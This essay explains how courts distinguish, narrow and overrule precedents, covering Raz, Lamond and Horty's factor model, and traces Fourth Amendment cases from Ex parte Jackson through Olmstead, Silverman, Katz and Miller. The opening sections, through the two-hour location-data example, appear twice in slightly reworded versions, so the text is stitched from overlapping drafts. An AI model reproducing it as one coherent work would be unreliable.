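# How courts and agencies limit binding rules when technology changes, and what this means for AI safety rules

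## How a court distinguishes a binding precedent

In common-law systems, such as those of England and the United States, courts make law as well as apply it. When a court settles a disputed point of law, its decision becomes a precedent. Later courts must follow it in cases that are alike in the relevant respects, even when they think it was mistaken. Lawyers call this duty stare decisis, Latin for "to stand by things decided".

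No two cases are identical, so judges who do not want to follow a precedent can look for a difference between the old case and the new one. If they treat the difference as relevant, they may decline to apply the precedent, which is called distinguishing it. New technology creates many such differences. For example, lawyers on both sides can find differences to argue over when a court considers whether a ruling about paper bank records applies to a phone's location history. Legislatures face a related difficulty when they write a statute around a particular device or technical quantity. Several AI safety laws, for example, use the amount of computation used in training to define which models they cover, but a developer may later reach the same capabilities in another way.

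### What binds, and whom

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, a common-law judgment typically has five parts: the facts, the legal question, the reasoning, the ruling on that question, and the result (who won). Lawyers usually identify the ruling with the holding (an older name is *ratio decidendi*), the part of a decision that binds later courts. The judges' other remarks are dicta, which later courts may find persuasive but can ignore.

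Judges rarely label the holding, so it can be hard to find. *The Adjudicative Model of Precedent* (Tyler, 2020) explains that in most jurisdictions a statement of law counts as a holding only if it was necessary to the outcome, and lawyers disagree about what "necessary" means. Suppose a court lets police read a customer's phone bill without a judge's approval and gives two reasons: the customer handed the information to the phone company, and a list of dialed numbers reveals little. If either reason would have been enough alone, it is hard to say which one binds. The answer will matter a good deal when police ask for records that reveal a lot.

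Courts also have to decide how abstractly to describe the facts. The encyclopedia's example is the case of a woman who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail in it. The court held the manufacturer liable although she had no contract with it. That result fits a rule about beverages, about anything people consume, or about any article that can injure someone if its maker is careless. Later judges look to the court's reasoning for the right level of abstraction, but sometimes the reasoning does not settle it.

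How strictly a court must follow a precedent depends on the court's place in the hierarchy. A federal trial judge in the United States must follow the court of appeals for the region, and both must follow the Supreme Court. Appeal courts generally follow their own earlier decisions too, but some can overrule them, which means declaring them wrong and ending their binding force. In the federal system, only the Supreme Court and a court of appeals sitting *en banc* (with its full bench instead of the usual panel of three) can do this. Every court may distinguish a precedent, however, so even a trial judge can decline to apply a Supreme Court ruling by pointing to a difference in the facts.

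### Distinguishing, narrowing and overruling

Courts can also narrow a precedent, a practice between distinguishing and overruling, by reading it to cover less than its words or reasons would most naturally cover. In *Narrowing Precedent in the Supreme Court* (2014), the law professor Richard Re identifies narrowing by asking whether the precedent, on its best reading, applies to the new facts, and whether the court applies it. If the answer to both is yes, the court follows the precedent. If the court applies a precedent whose best reading does not reach the new facts, it extends the precedent. If the court declines to apply a precedent, it distinguishes the precedent when the best reading does not reach the new facts, and narrows it when the best reading does.

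Many scholars think narrowing a precedent is a way of overruling it while avoiding the blame. Barry Friedman, Re's main opponent, calls it "stealth overruling" and argues that it hides changes in constitutional law from the public. Re replies that dissenting Justices expose it. In *Ledbetter v. Goodyear* (2007), a pay discrimination case that arguably narrowed an older ruling, Justice Ginsburg read her dissent aloud from the bench, the press reported it, and Congress changed the law. The example only partly supports Re's reply, because the public objected to the effect on employees and hardly anyone mentioned the older ruling. Re concludes that people notice much the same things whether a court narrows a precedent or overrules it, but the reaction could equally mean that people do not notice what happens to precedents at all.

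Legal writers use these terms differently. *Disfavored Supreme Court Precedent in the Lower Federal Courts* groups together narrowing, stealth overruling and confining a case to its particular facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes distinguishing as declining to follow an earlier ruling even though the new facts fall within it. Some of what the encyclopedia treats as routine distinguishing would therefore be narrowing in Re's sense, if the best reading of the earlier case has no room for the exception. Lawyers who agree about what a court did can still disagree about whether it distinguished or narrowed the earlier case, because they disagree about the best reading of that case.

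### Do precedents lay down rules or weigh reasons?

Two cases always differ in some way, so if a court may avoid a precedent by finding a difference, it is unclear what the precedent requires. In 1979 the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who treated holdings as rules, argued that a court that distinguishes a precedent is modifying the earlier rule. The court may do this only if the new rule keeps all the earlier rule's conditions and adds to them, making it strictly narrower, and still produces the earlier court's result on the earlier facts.

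The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the law of trusts. A trustee wrongly gives trust property to someone who pays nothing and does not know of the wrong. The court rules that anyone who receives trust property in breach of trust, without paying, must give it back. In a later case, the recipient also paid nothing but had since used the property as security for a loan. The later court can add an exception for recipients who relied on the gift to their own disadvantage. This keeps all the original conditions, and the first recipient, who had not relied on the gift, would still lose. The later court could not limit the rule to recipients who acted in bad faith, because the first recipient acted in good faith and the amended rule would no longer support the first result.

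These limits are odd for a rule. People make rules so that a whole class of cases comes out the same way despite small variations, yet even a lower court may narrow a higher court's rule, provided it leaves the original result in place. Raz suggested also limiting courts to the changes the earlier court would have made. Frederick Schauer proposed a presumption against distinguishing. Either would make the practice more like ordinary rule-following, but according to the encyclopedia, courts do not consistently observe either one.

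*Do Precedents Create Rules?* (Lamond 2005) starts from the same oddity but argues that precedents do not create rules. A precedent records a decision on the balance of reasons in one case, and later courts must treat that decision as correct. The holding lists the facts that the court found sufficient for one side to win, given everything on the other side. When a new case contains those facts and others, the later court asks whether the additional facts justify a different result. It may not rely on a fact that was also present in the earlier case, because that would imply that the earlier court had weighed the reasons wrongly.

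Lamond's and Raz's accounts may not be far apart. McBride (2018), in *No Reasons*, argues that the core of Lamond's account permits and forbids exactly the same decisions as Raz's. If so, the accounts differ only about why courts may distinguish precedents.

### Horty's model

John Horty, a philosopher at the University of Maryland, has formalized the idea of precedents as weighed reasons, most fully in *The Logic of Precedent* (2025). His model represents a case as a set of factors, each favoring one side. In a precedent, W is the set of factors that favored the winner, and L is the set that favored the loser. The court gives some or all of the factors in W as its reason for the decision. This reason, R, is the central part of the holding.

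The court's decision ranked R above L. It also ranked R above every smaller set of factors from L, because if R beats the loser's whole case, it beats any part of it. Any larger set of winning-side factors that contains R ranks above L and those smaller sets too. Precedents add up to a collection of such rankings, and a later court's decision must not make that collection inconsistent. The rankings are inconsistent if two sets of factors each rank above the other.

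Now take a new case, with factors W′ for the side that won before and L′ for the side that lost. The precedent dictates the outcome when two things are true:

- R is contained in W′, so the winning reason is present again.
- L′ is contained in L, so the losing side has no factor it lacked before.

To prove this, suppose the court decides for the other side for some reason S taken from L′. The court then ranks S above everything in W′, and therefore above R. But every factor in S was also in L, so the earlier court had already ranked R above S. The two rankings contradict each other, which the model forbids. If L′ contains a new factor, the argument fails, because the court can give a reason that includes the new factor, and the earlier court did not rank any set containing it. Unless some other precedent has dealt with that factor, the court may decide either way.

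Horty shows that this model is equivalent to Raz's conditions on changing a rule. This makes Raz's conditions somewhat less strange, since a court that keeps the old rule's requirements and preserves the old result also respects the old ranking.

In other models, precedents bind more loosely or more tightly. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) describes the result model, in which a precedent controls a later case only if that case is at least as strong for the same side, meaning it has all the factors that favored the earlier winner and no new ones against that side. Horty's version requires only R, so a precedent controls more cases. In a strict model, a precedent binds whenever its reason applies, regardless of new factors on the other side, which effectively abolishes distinguishing.

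In real case law, precedents may also conflict before the new case arrives, with one favoring the plaintiff and another the defendant. The factors alone cannot resolve this conflict. *When Precedents Clash* (2024) therefore uses the hierarchy of courts. If one of the conflicting decisions ignored a higher court's precedent, it counts as *per incuriam*, made in disregard of binding law, and the court can decline to follow it.

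### The Fourth Amendment terms

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches and seizures. A *search* in the constitutional sense is a government intrusion, and for it to be reasonable, the police usually need a *warrant*, which is a judge's order authorizing the search. The police must show probable cause to get a warrant, and it must specify where they may search and what they may seize. If a police action is not a search in this sense, this protection does not apply, and the police need neither a warrant nor a good reason.

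Under *Katz v. United States* (1967), the government conducts a search whenever it violates a person's *reasonable expectation of privacy*, according to *Fourth Amendment Anti-Theory*, a review of Orin Kerr's book *The Digital Fourth Amendment*. Under the *third-party doctrine*, however, a person has no Fourth Amendment protection in information they voluntarily give to someone else, such as a bank or a phone company.

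Courts often exclude evidence that the police obtained through an unlawful search, but under the *good-faith exception*, prosecutors may still use it if the police reasonably relied on the law or on a warrant. A defendant can therefore show that a search was unlawful and still fail to have the evidence excluded. A court can also decide the case on good faith without deciding whether there was a search, which leaves later courts no holding to follow on that question.

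### A worked example: two hours of location data

Suppose a court has held that police conducted a search when they obtained a person's location records from a phone company. (This is a much simplified version of *Carpenter v. United States*, decided in 2018.) Two factors favored the individual. The records were revealing, and the person had not voluntarily shared them. One factor, that a third party held the records, favored the government. By giving both of the individual's factors as its reason, the court ranked them together above the government's factor.

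In the next case, the police obtain only two hours of data, and the government adds this fact to its side. The other factors are all present again. These are the main rulings open to the court.

| Ruling and reason | What the new ruling ranks higher | Consistent with the precedent? |
|---|---|---|
| A search, because the data are revealing and not voluntarily shared | The individual's two factors, above "held by a third party" and "only two hours" together | Yes |
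| No search, because a third party held the data and there were only two hours of them | The government's two factors together, above the individual's two | Yes |
| No search, because there were only two hours of data | "Only two hours" alone, above the individual's two factors | Yes |
| No search, because a third party held the data | "Held by a third party" alone, above the individual's two factors | No |

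The court can therefore rule for either side, but if it rules for the government, the short duration has to be part of the reason. The reasons it chooses will also affect later cases. A ruling based on "only two hours" alone would cover two hours of data from a tracker that the police had planted themselves, with no third party involved, unless the individual in that case offered a new factor. If the ruling were instead based on both government factors, it would not cover that case.

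If the government had won the first case, a later defendant could have used the same procedure to avoid the precedent, by pointing to something new in the individual's favor.

Either ruling would have been consistent with the precedent, so a critic cannot use it alone to show that the court was wrong to rule for the government. The ruling would be an error within the model if, in a second precedent, an individual had won for the same reason even though the police had taken just as little data. Without such a precedent, the critic has to argue about whether two hours *should* count.

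One way to do this is to deny that duration is a separate factor. The model takes the list of factors as given, so someone must first decide which facts belong on it. The data in the new case also came from a different phone, which nobody would list as a factor. A critic might say that duration matters only because longer records reveal more, so counting "revealing" for the individual and "only two hours" for the government counts one consideration twice. But the government can reply that two hours of data are not revealing at all. The reason that decided the earlier case would then be missing, and the precedent would not apply. Horty has a version of the model in which factors come in degrees, which suits this kind of dispute better, but a court would still have to judge how revealing the data must be.

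The critic can find a sharper test in Lamond's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it. A court may distinguish only if the new fact makes the case against the earlier outcome stronger than it was on the earlier facts alone. Otherwise, relying on the new fact amounts to saying that the precedent was wrong. Here the critic would argue that two hours are enough to show a visit to a clinic or a night-time meeting, and that the phone's owner did no more to volunteer those two hours than any others. The government would answer that two hours cannot show the pattern of someone's life. This disagreement is about privacy, and I doubt any theory of precedent could settle it.

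## How a court distinguishes a binding precedent

In common-law systems, such as those of England and the United States, courts make law as well as apply it. When a court settles a disputed point of law, its decision becomes a precedent, which later courts must follow in cases that are alike in the respects that matter. Lawyers call this duty stare decisis, Latin for "to stand by things decided." It applies even when the later judges think the earlier decision was wrong.

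No two cases are alike in every respect, so judges who do not want to follow a precedent can look for a difference between the old case and the new one. If they treat the difference as relevant, they may distinguish the precedent, which means declining to apply it. New technology creates many such differences. Lawyers can argue about whether a ruling on paper bank records applies to a phone's location history, and both sides will find differences that suit them. Legislatures face a related difficulty when they write a statute around a particular device or technical quantity. Several AI safety laws, for example, identify the models they cover by the amount of computation used to train them, and a developer may later reach the same capabilities in another way.

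### What binds, and whom

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* lists five parts that a common-law judgment typically has: the facts, the legal question, the reasoning, a ruling that answers the question, and the result (who won). Lawyers usually identify the ruling with the holding, formerly called the *ratio decidendi*, which is the part of a decision that binds later courts. The judges' other remarks are dicta, which later courts may find persuasive but can ignore.

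Finding the holding takes work, because judges rarely label it. In most jurisdictions, as Tyler explains in *The Adjudicative Model of Precedent* (2020), a statement of law counts as a holding only if it was necessary to the outcome, and lawyers disagree about what "necessary" means. Suppose a court lets police read a customer's phone bill without a judge's approval, both because the customer gave the information to the phone company and because a list of dialed numbers reveals little. If either reason would have been enough alone, it is hard to say which one binds. The answer matters a good deal when police later ask for a kind of record that reveals a lot.

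Courts also have to decide how abstractly to describe the facts. The encyclopedia's example is the case of a woman who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail in it. The court held the manufacturer liable although she had no contract with the manufacturer. That result is consistent with a rule about beverages, about anything people consume, or about any article that can injure someone if its maker is careless. Later judges look to the court's reasoning to decide how broad the rule is, but sometimes the reasoning does not settle it either.

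How strongly a precedent binds a court depends on the court's place in the hierarchy. A federal trial judge in the United States must follow the court of appeals for the region, and both must follow the Supreme Court. Appeal courts generally follow their own earlier decisions too, but some can overrule a decision, which means declaring it wrong and ending its binding force. In the federal system, only the Supreme Court and a court of appeals sitting *en banc* (with its full bench instead of the usual panel of three) can do this. Every court may distinguish a precedent, so even a trial judge can decline to apply a Supreme Court ruling by pointing to a difference in the facts.

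### Distinguishing, narrowing and overruling

Narrowing a precedent falls between distinguishing and overruling it. A court narrows a precedent when it reads it to cover less than its words or reasons would most naturally cover, without overruling it. *Narrowing Precedent in the Supreme Court* (2014), by the law professor Richard Re, classifies how courts use precedent by two questions: whether the precedent, on its best reading, applies to the new facts, and whether the court applies it. If the best reading covers the new facts, a court that applies the precedent follows it, and a court that declines to apply it narrows it. If the best reading does not cover the new facts, a court that applies the precedent extends it, and a court that declines to apply it distinguishes it.

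Critics think narrowing a precedent lets courts overrule cases while avoiding the blame. Barry Friedman, Re's main opponent, calls it "stealth overruling" and argues that it hides changes in constitutional law from the public. Re replies that dissenting Justices expose it. In *Ledbetter v. Goodyear* (2007), a pay discrimination case that arguably narrowed an older ruling, Justice Ginsburg read her dissent from the bench, the press reported it, and Congress changed the law. But the public objected to the effect on employees and paid no attention to the older ruling. Re concludes that people notice much the same things whether a court narrows a precedent or overrules it, though it could equally mean that people do not notice what happens to precedents at all.

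Legal writers use these terms differently. *Disfavored Supreme Court Precedent in the Lower Federal Courts* groups narrowing, stealth overruling and the confining of a case to its particular facts under one heading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes distinguishing as declining to follow an earlier ruling even though the new facts fall within it. Some of what the encyclopedia treats as routine distinguishing would therefore be narrowing in Re's sense, if the best reading of the earlier case leaves no room for the exception. Lawyers who agree about everything a court did can still disagree about whether it distinguished or narrowed the earlier case, because they disagree about the best reading of that case.

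### Do precedents lay down rules or weigh reasons?

Any two cases differ in some way, so if a court may avoid following a precedent by finding a difference, it is unclear how the precedent binds anyone. In 1979 the legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave an answer that treats holdings as rules. In Raz's view, a court that distinguishes a precedent is modifying the earlier rule, and it must meet two requirements. It must keep all the rule's conditions and add at least one more, which makes the rule narrower. The new rule must also produce the same result on the facts of the earlier case.

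The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from trust law. A trustee wrongly gives trust property to someone who pays nothing and doesn't know of the wrong. The court rules that anyone who receives trust property in breach of trust, without paying for it, must return it. In a later case, the recipient also paid nothing but has since used the property as security for a loan. The later court can add an exception for recipients who relied on the gift to their own disadvantage. This keeps all the rule's original conditions, and the first recipient, who had not relied on the gift, would still have to return the property. The later court cannot limit the rule to recipients who acted in bad faith, because the first recipient acted in good faith and the amended rule would no longer support the first result.

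These limits are odd for a rule. People make rules so that a class of cases comes out the same way despite small variations, yet even a lower court may narrow a higher court's rule, as long as it leaves the original result in place. Raz suggested a further limit, that a court should make only the changes the earlier court would have made. Frederick Schauer proposed a presumption against distinguishing. Either would make the practice look more like ordinary rule-following, but according to the encyclopedia, courts do not consistently observe either.

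Grant Lamond argues in *Do Precedents Create Rules?* (2005) that precedents do not create rules. On his account, a precedent records a court's decision on the balance of reasons in one case, and later courts must treat that decision as correct. The holding lists the facts that the court found sufficient for one side to win, given the opposing considerations in that case. When a new case contains those facts and others, the later court asks whether the additional facts justify a different result. It may not justify that result by a fact that was present in the first case, because that would imply that the earlier court weighed the reasons wrongly.

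McBride (2018) argues in *No Reasons* that the core of Lamond's account gives the same results as Raz's. If so, the two accounts differ about why courts may distinguish, but a judge could switch from one to the other without changing any rulings.

### Horty's model

John Horty, a philosopher at the University of Maryland, has turned the idea of precedents as weighed reasons into a formal model, most fully in *The Logic of Precedent* (2025). The model represents a case as a set of factors, each favoring one side. In a precedent, W is the set of factors that favored the winner, and L is the set that favored the loser. The court chooses some or all of the factors in W as its reason for the decision, and this reason, R, is the central part of the holding.

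The court's decision ranked R above L. Because R ranks above all of the losing side's factors together, it also ranks above any smaller selection of them. Any larger set of winning-side factors that contains R ranks above L and those smaller selections too. Each precedent adds rankings like these. A later court's decision must not make the accumulated rankings inconsistent, that is, no two sets of factors may each rank above the other.

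Now take a new case, with factors W′ for the side that won before and L′ for the side that lost. The precedent dictates the outcome when two things are true:

- W′ includes all of R, so the winning reason is present again.
- L includes all of L′, so the losing side has no factor it lacked before.

To prove this, suppose the court decides for the other side, for some reason S taken from L′. Its decision ranks S above everything in W′, and therefore above R. But every factor in S was also in L, so the earlier court had already ranked R above S. R and S now each rank above the other, which is the contradiction the model forbids. The proof fails if L′ contains a new factor, because the court can give a reason that includes that factor, and the precedent contains no ranking of any set that includes it. Unless another precedent has dealt with the new factor, the court may decide either way.

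Horty shows that this model is equivalent to Raz's conditions on changing a rule. This makes Raz's conditions seem somewhat less strange, since a court that keeps the old rule's requirements and preserves the old result also respects the old ranking.

Other models make precedents bind in fewer or more cases. In the result model, as *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) describes it, a precedent controls only a case at least as strong for the same side, with all of the earlier winner's factors present and no new factors for the other side. Horty's version requires only R instead of all the winner's factors, so it covers more cases. In a strict model, the precedent binds whenever its reason applies, even if there are new factors for the other side, so courts effectively can't distinguish it.

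Precedents may also conflict before the new case arrives, with one favoring the plaintiff and another the defendant. The factors alone cannot resolve the conflict. *When Precedents Clash* (2024) also uses the hierarchy of courts. If one of the conflicting decisions ignored a higher court's precedent, it counts as *per incuriam*, a decision in disregard of binding law, and can be excluded.

### The Fourth Amendment terms

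The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches and seizures. A government intrusion that counts as a *search* under the amendment must be reasonable, which usually means that the police need a *warrant*, a judge's order authorizing the search. To get one, the police must show probable cause, and the warrant must specify where they may search and what they may seize. If what the police did was not a search, the protection against unreasonable searches does not apply, and they need neither a warrant nor a good reason.

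Under *Katz v. United States* (1967), a search occurs whenever the government violates a person's *reasonable expectation of privacy*, according to *Fourth Amendment Anti-Theory*, a review of Orin Kerr's 2025 book *The Digital Fourth Amendment*. The *third-party doctrine* excludes a large category of information from Fourth Amendment protection, namely information that a person voluntarily gives to someone else, such as a bank or a phone company.

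Courts often exclude evidence that the police obtained through an unlawful search, but under the *good-faith exception* prosecutors may still use it if the police reasonably relied on the law or on a warrant. A court can therefore rule that a search was unlawful and still admit the evidence. It can also apply the exception without deciding whether there was a search, which leaves later courts no holding on that question to follow.

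### A worked example: two hours of location data

Suppose a court has held that police conducted a search when they obtained a person's location records from a phone company. (This is a much simplified version of *Carpenter v. United States* (2018).) The two factors favoring the individual were that the records were revealing and that the person had not voluntarily shared them. The only factor favoring the government was that a third party held the records. By giving both of the individual's factors as its reason, the court ranked them together above the government's factor.

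In the next case, the police obtain only two hours of data, and the government adds this to the factors in its favor. The other factors are all present again. These are the main rulings open to the court.

| Ruling and reason | What the new ruling ranks higher | Consistent with the precedent? |
|---|---|---|
| A search, because the data are revealing and not voluntarily shared | The individual's two factors, above "held by a third party" and "only two hours" together | Yes |
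| No search, because a third party held the data and there were only two hours of them | The government's two factors together, above the individual's two | Yes |
| No search, because there were only two hours of data | "Only two hours" alone, above the individual's two factors | Yes |
| No search, because a third party held the data | "Held by a third party" alone, above the individual's two factors | No |

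So the court can rule for either side, but not for any reason it likes. If it rules for the government, the short duration has to be part of the reason. The reason it chooses will also affect later cases. Suppose the police later collect two hours of data from a tracker they planted themselves. A ruling that rests on "only two hours" alone would cover that case unless the individual offered a new factor, but a ruling that rests on both government factors would not, because no third party was involved.

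Either side can use this procedure. If the government had won the first case, a later defendant could have distinguished the precedent by pointing to something new that favored the individual.

A critic cannot use the precedent alone to show that the court was wrong to rule for the government, because both outcomes are consistent with it. The ruling would be an error within the model if the critic could find a second precedent in which an individual won for the same reason even though the police had taken just as little data. Without one, the critic has to argue about whether two hours should count.

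One way to do this is to deny that duration is a separate factor. The model doesn't determine which differences count as factors, so somebody has to decide. The data in the new case also came from a different phone, and perhaps a different day of the week, but nobody would list those differences as factors. A critic might argue that duration matters only because longer records reveal more, so "revealing" already accounts for it. This is risky because the government can reply that two hours of data are not revealing at all, in which case the winning reason would be missing and the precedent would not apply. Horty has a version of the model in which factors come in degrees, which suits this dispute better, but a court would still have to decide how revealing the data must be.

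The critic can use a sharper test from Lamond's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it. A court may distinguish a precedent only if the new fact makes the case against the earlier outcome stronger than it was on the earlier facts alone. Otherwise, relying on the new fact implies that the precedent was wrong. The critic would argue that two hours are enough to show a visit to a clinic or a late-night meeting, and that the phone's owner did not share those two hours any more voluntarily than the rest. The government would answer that two hours cannot show the pattern of someone's life. A theory of precedent cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about privacy.

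Either side might also use Kerr's more general argument, which he calls equilibrium-adjustment. He thinks courts can adopt a stricter rule when a new technology dramatically expands the government's power, and loosen the rule when technology reduces that power, to restore the old balance. This argument is hard to apply to the two-hour case. Police could always tail a suspect for an afternoon, so two hours of data may add little to their power. But they could never go back and tail someone through an afternoon that had already passed. *Fourth Amendment Anti-Theory* argues that Kerr's mixture of analogy and adjustment can justify virtually any result, and on these facts the criticism looks fair.

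### When lower courts narrow Supreme Court rulings

The second case is often before a lower court, and the precedent is the Supreme Court's. *Narrowing Supreme Court Precedent from Below* (Re 2016) argues that lower courts often adopt a narrower reading of such precedents than the most persuasive one, and that this is usually legitimate if the narrower reading is reasonable. Judges nonetheless commonly describe the duty to follow Supreme Court precedent as absolute. Re accepts that narrowing challenges the Court's authority and can make the law differ from place to place, but it also lets lower courts update obsolete precedents and limit the damage from mistaken ones.

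Whether a lower court can legitimately narrow a Supreme Court precedent depends mostly on whether the precedent is ambiguous. In *When lower courts don't follow Supreme Court precedent* (SCOTUSblog, 2016), Re says that narrowing a clear precedent from below is generally no more legitimate than overruling it from below. Where the precedent is unclear, he treats the ambiguity as a kind of delegation. People affected by an unclear ruling also know not to rely on it too heavily, so a narrow reading disrupts fewer plans. In an interview published as Levy and Re's *Precedent's Unfulfilled Promise* (2019), Re said that a lower court should narrow Supreme Court precedents less often than the Supreme Court does, because a lower court can never overrule them.

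Re's hardest example is *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008), which gave foreign prisoners at Guantánamo Bay the right to challenge their detention in court. Several judges on the appeals court that handled the resulting cases openly criticized the decision and read it narrowly. Re thinks they may have acted properly if a lower court's job is to predict what the Supreme Court would do, since the Supreme Court never stepped in, but not if its job is to treat the Supreme Court's decisions as authoritative even when they are wrong.

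Re's view and Horty's model can lead to different results in the two-hour case. Suppose the Supreme Court's opinion in the first case had said that police need a warrant for location records "of any length". On Re's view, that is clear language, and a lower court should not make an exception for two hours of records. In Horty's model, the sentence has no force by itself, because lower courts are bound by how the Court ranked the factors before it, and short duration was not one of them. A lawyer for the government would add that the sentence is dicta, because the Court was considering a much longer set of records and did not need to address short ones.

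## Telephone taps, business records and tracking beepers, 1928 to 1984

The Fourth Amendment protects "persons, houses, papers, and effects", and none of these words obviously describes a telephone call. When the Supreme Court first considered wiretapping, in 1928, its closest precedent on private messages was a fifty-year-old case about mail.

### Sealed letters and telephone calls

In that earlier case, *Ex parte Jackson* (1878), a federal court had fined a man $100 for mailing a lottery circular in New York. The U.S. Supreme Court refused to release him, but Justice Field wrote that officials need a warrant to open a sealed letter in the mail, just as they would if the sender had kept it at home. This statement was arguably dicta, because the record did not show whether the man's envelope had been sealed, and the Court had only to decide whether Congress could ban lottery circulars from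 the mail. Later Justices treated it as law anyway.

The telephone case was the U.S. Supreme Court's *Olmstead v. United States* (1928). Roy Olmstead ran an illegal liquor business in Seattle during Prohibition. It had at least fifty employees and sales of more than $2 million a year, and customers ordered by phone. Federal agents tapped eight telephones for nearly five months, and their notes filled 775 typed pages. The agents attached their wires in the basement of an office building and in the streets near the defendants' houses, without entering any defendant's home or office.

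The defendants argued that a call deserved the same protection as a sealed letter. Chief Justice Taft, writing for a majority of five, held that *Jackson* did not apply. He reasoned that a letter is a paper, whereas the agents had taken nothing tangible and only listened. He also noted that the government had a monopoly on carrying letters and made it illegal for postmasters to open them, but took "no such care" of telephone messages. Taft added that people who install a telephone intend to project their voices to people outside the house.

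Taft also had to deal with *Gouled v. United States* (1921), in which a soldier working for Army intelligence had pretended to pay a suspect a friendly visit and taken papers from his office. The Court had called this an unreasonable search although the soldier had used no force. Taft openly narrowed that ruling, writing that it "must be confined to the precise state of facts" in its record.

Justice Brandeis, in dissent, saw no essential difference between a sealed letter and a private call. He quoted a lower-court judge who had acknowledged that a letter is visible, tangible and sealed and a call is not, but called these "distinctions without a difference". Brandeis thought tapping was worse than opening mail, because an agent tapping one line overhears everyone who calls it, on any subject. He also expected the problem to grow, since the government might one day find ways to reproduce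 private papers in court without removing them from their drawers.

Brandeis had the better reading of *Jackson*. On Lamond's test, a new fact must strengthen the case against the earlier outcome, and it is hard to see why a private message should deserve less protection because it isn't written down. The postal monopoly is a more serious difference, since a government that forbids people to send letters any other way arguably owes them more protection. But Field had written that no law of Congress could authorize officials to invade the secrecy of sealed letters, and he had not derived that protection from postal statutes. Taft therefore made a limit on Congress depend partly on what Congress had enacted.

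Taft did say that Congress could protect telephone calls by statute. Section 605 of the Communications Act of 1934 barred people from intercepting a communication and divulging it without the sender's permission. The Supreme Court held in *Nardone v. United States* (1937) that this section kept federal agents' wiretap evidence out of federal trials.

### Microphones on the wall and in the wall

Agents could also listen without touching a telephone wire. In *Goldman v. United States* (1942), agents investigating lawyers suspected of bankruptcy fraud entered one lawyer's office at night and hid a listening device in the wall. The device failed the next day, and they then went to the office next door and pressed a detectaphone, a sensitive microphone with an amplifier, against the shared wall. The lower courts found that the entry had not materially helped the agents, so the Supreme Court disregarded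 it.

Section 605 did not help the defendants, although the agents had heard one of them talking on the telephone. The Court read the statute as a protection "of the means of communication and not of the secrecy of the conversation", so an agent who heard someone's voice through a wall had not intercepted anything on the wire. Because Congress had written its rule around one technology, the rule did not stop agents from getting the same words in another way.

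On the constitutional question, the defendants tried to distinguish *Olmstead*. They argued that a telephone user sends his voice out of the building and takes the risk that someone will intercept it, while they had been talking inside an office and meant their words to stay there. In Horty's terms, this was a new factor in their favor, so the Court was free to rule for them. The Court called the distinction "too nice for practical application" and declined to overrule *Olmstead*. Chief Justice Stone and Justice Frankfurter would have overruled it, but they agreed that the two cases were alike in principle.

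The Court did find a distinction in *Silverman v. United States* (1961). Police in Washington, D.C., listened to a gambling operation from the vacant house next door, using a microphone with a spike about a foot long. They pushed the spike into the shared wall until it touched a heating duct, which carried conversations from both floors. According to *The Two Tests of Search Law* (2025), the lower courts seemed to agree that the spike had gone about seven inches into a wall 13 or 14 inches thick, which would put its tip a fraction of an inch past the midpoint.

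The lower courts thought the spike's intrusion was too slight to matter. The defendants' lawyer, Edward Bennett Williams, asked the Supreme Court to abandon the physical test and described a microphone that could pick up a conversation from three hundred yards away. Justice Stewart avoided that question. Because the spike had entered the gamblers' premises, the Court could rule for them without overturning *Goldman*. It declined "to go beyond it, by even a fraction of an inch".

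Stewart extended protection by distinguishing a precedent that favored the police, whereas Taft had helped the police by distinguishing one that favored the individual. The extension was small, because police could still listen if they kept the microphone on their own side of the wall. Justice Douglas agreed with the result but complained that stare decisis had led the Court into "a matching of cases on irrelevant facts". He thought the invasion of privacy was as great whether or not the device pierced the wall. Such comparisons continued for a few more years. In *Clinton v. Virginia* (1964), the Court reversed another conviction in a few lines, and Justice Clark joined because the police's spiked microphone had gone in far enough to count as a trespass.

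### *Katz* abandons the physical test

Charles Katz placed bets by phone from a public booth in Los Angeles. FBI agents attached a microphone to the outside of the booth and made six recordings of about three minutes each. The appeals court correctly followed *Olmstead* and *Goldman* and upheld his conviction because neither the agents nor their microphone had entered the booth.

In *Katz v. United States* (1967), Stewart again wrote for the Court, this time without trying to distinguish the earlier cases. He wrote that the Fourth Amendment "protects people, not places" and that later decisions had eroded *Olmstead* and *Goldman* so much that their trespass doctrine no longer controlled. Justice Harlan said more plainly that the Court was overruling both cases. He called the old limit "bad physics as well as bad law" and proposed the test that later courts adopted: the person must actually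 expect privacy, and society must be prepared to recognize that expectation as reasonable.

Stewart himself caused part of the erosion. He cited *Silverman* to show that a search did not require a "technical trespass" under local property law. *Silverman* contains that remark, but the Court there set aside only the local law on shared walls and based its decision on the physical intrusion. *The Two Tests of Search Law* calls his citation a misuse of the case. Stewart wrote both opinions, so he presumably knew what *Silverman* had decided.

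Justice Black, the only dissenter, thought *Olmstead* had held that nobody can "search" or "seize" a conversation, and he denied that the decision depended on trespass. If he was right, Stewart needed to do more than discredit the trespass doctrine. Black also argued that the Framers knew about eavesdropping, which in their day meant listening under the eaves of houses, and would have mentioned it if they had wanted to restrict it.

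The government also argued that its agents had relied on *Olmstead* and *Goldman*, but the Court refused to excuse them on that ground. The recordings would probably be admissible under today's good-faith exception, because in *Davis v. United States* (2011) the Court allowed evidence from searches that police made in reasonable reliance on binding appellate precedent. A defendant in Katz's position could therefore persuade the Court to change the law but still have his conviction upheld.

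### Bank records and dialed numbers

*Katz* also suggested a limit on Fourth Amendment protection. Stewart wrote that the amendment does not protect what a person "knowingly exposes to the public", and Justice White noted that the Court's decisions on informers still stood. Under those decisions, people who talked to someone took the risk that the listener would report the conversation to the police.

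The Court applied this idea to bank records in *United States v. Miller* (1976). Federal agents investigating untaxed whiskey had used subpoenas to get a man's checks, deposit slips and account statements from two banks. The Court held that he had no Fourth Amendment interest in them, because they were the banks' business records and he had taken the risk, by revealing his affairs to the banks, that the banks would tell the government. *Jackson* did not protect these records, because a bank reads a check to process it, while the post office carries a sealed letter without opening it.

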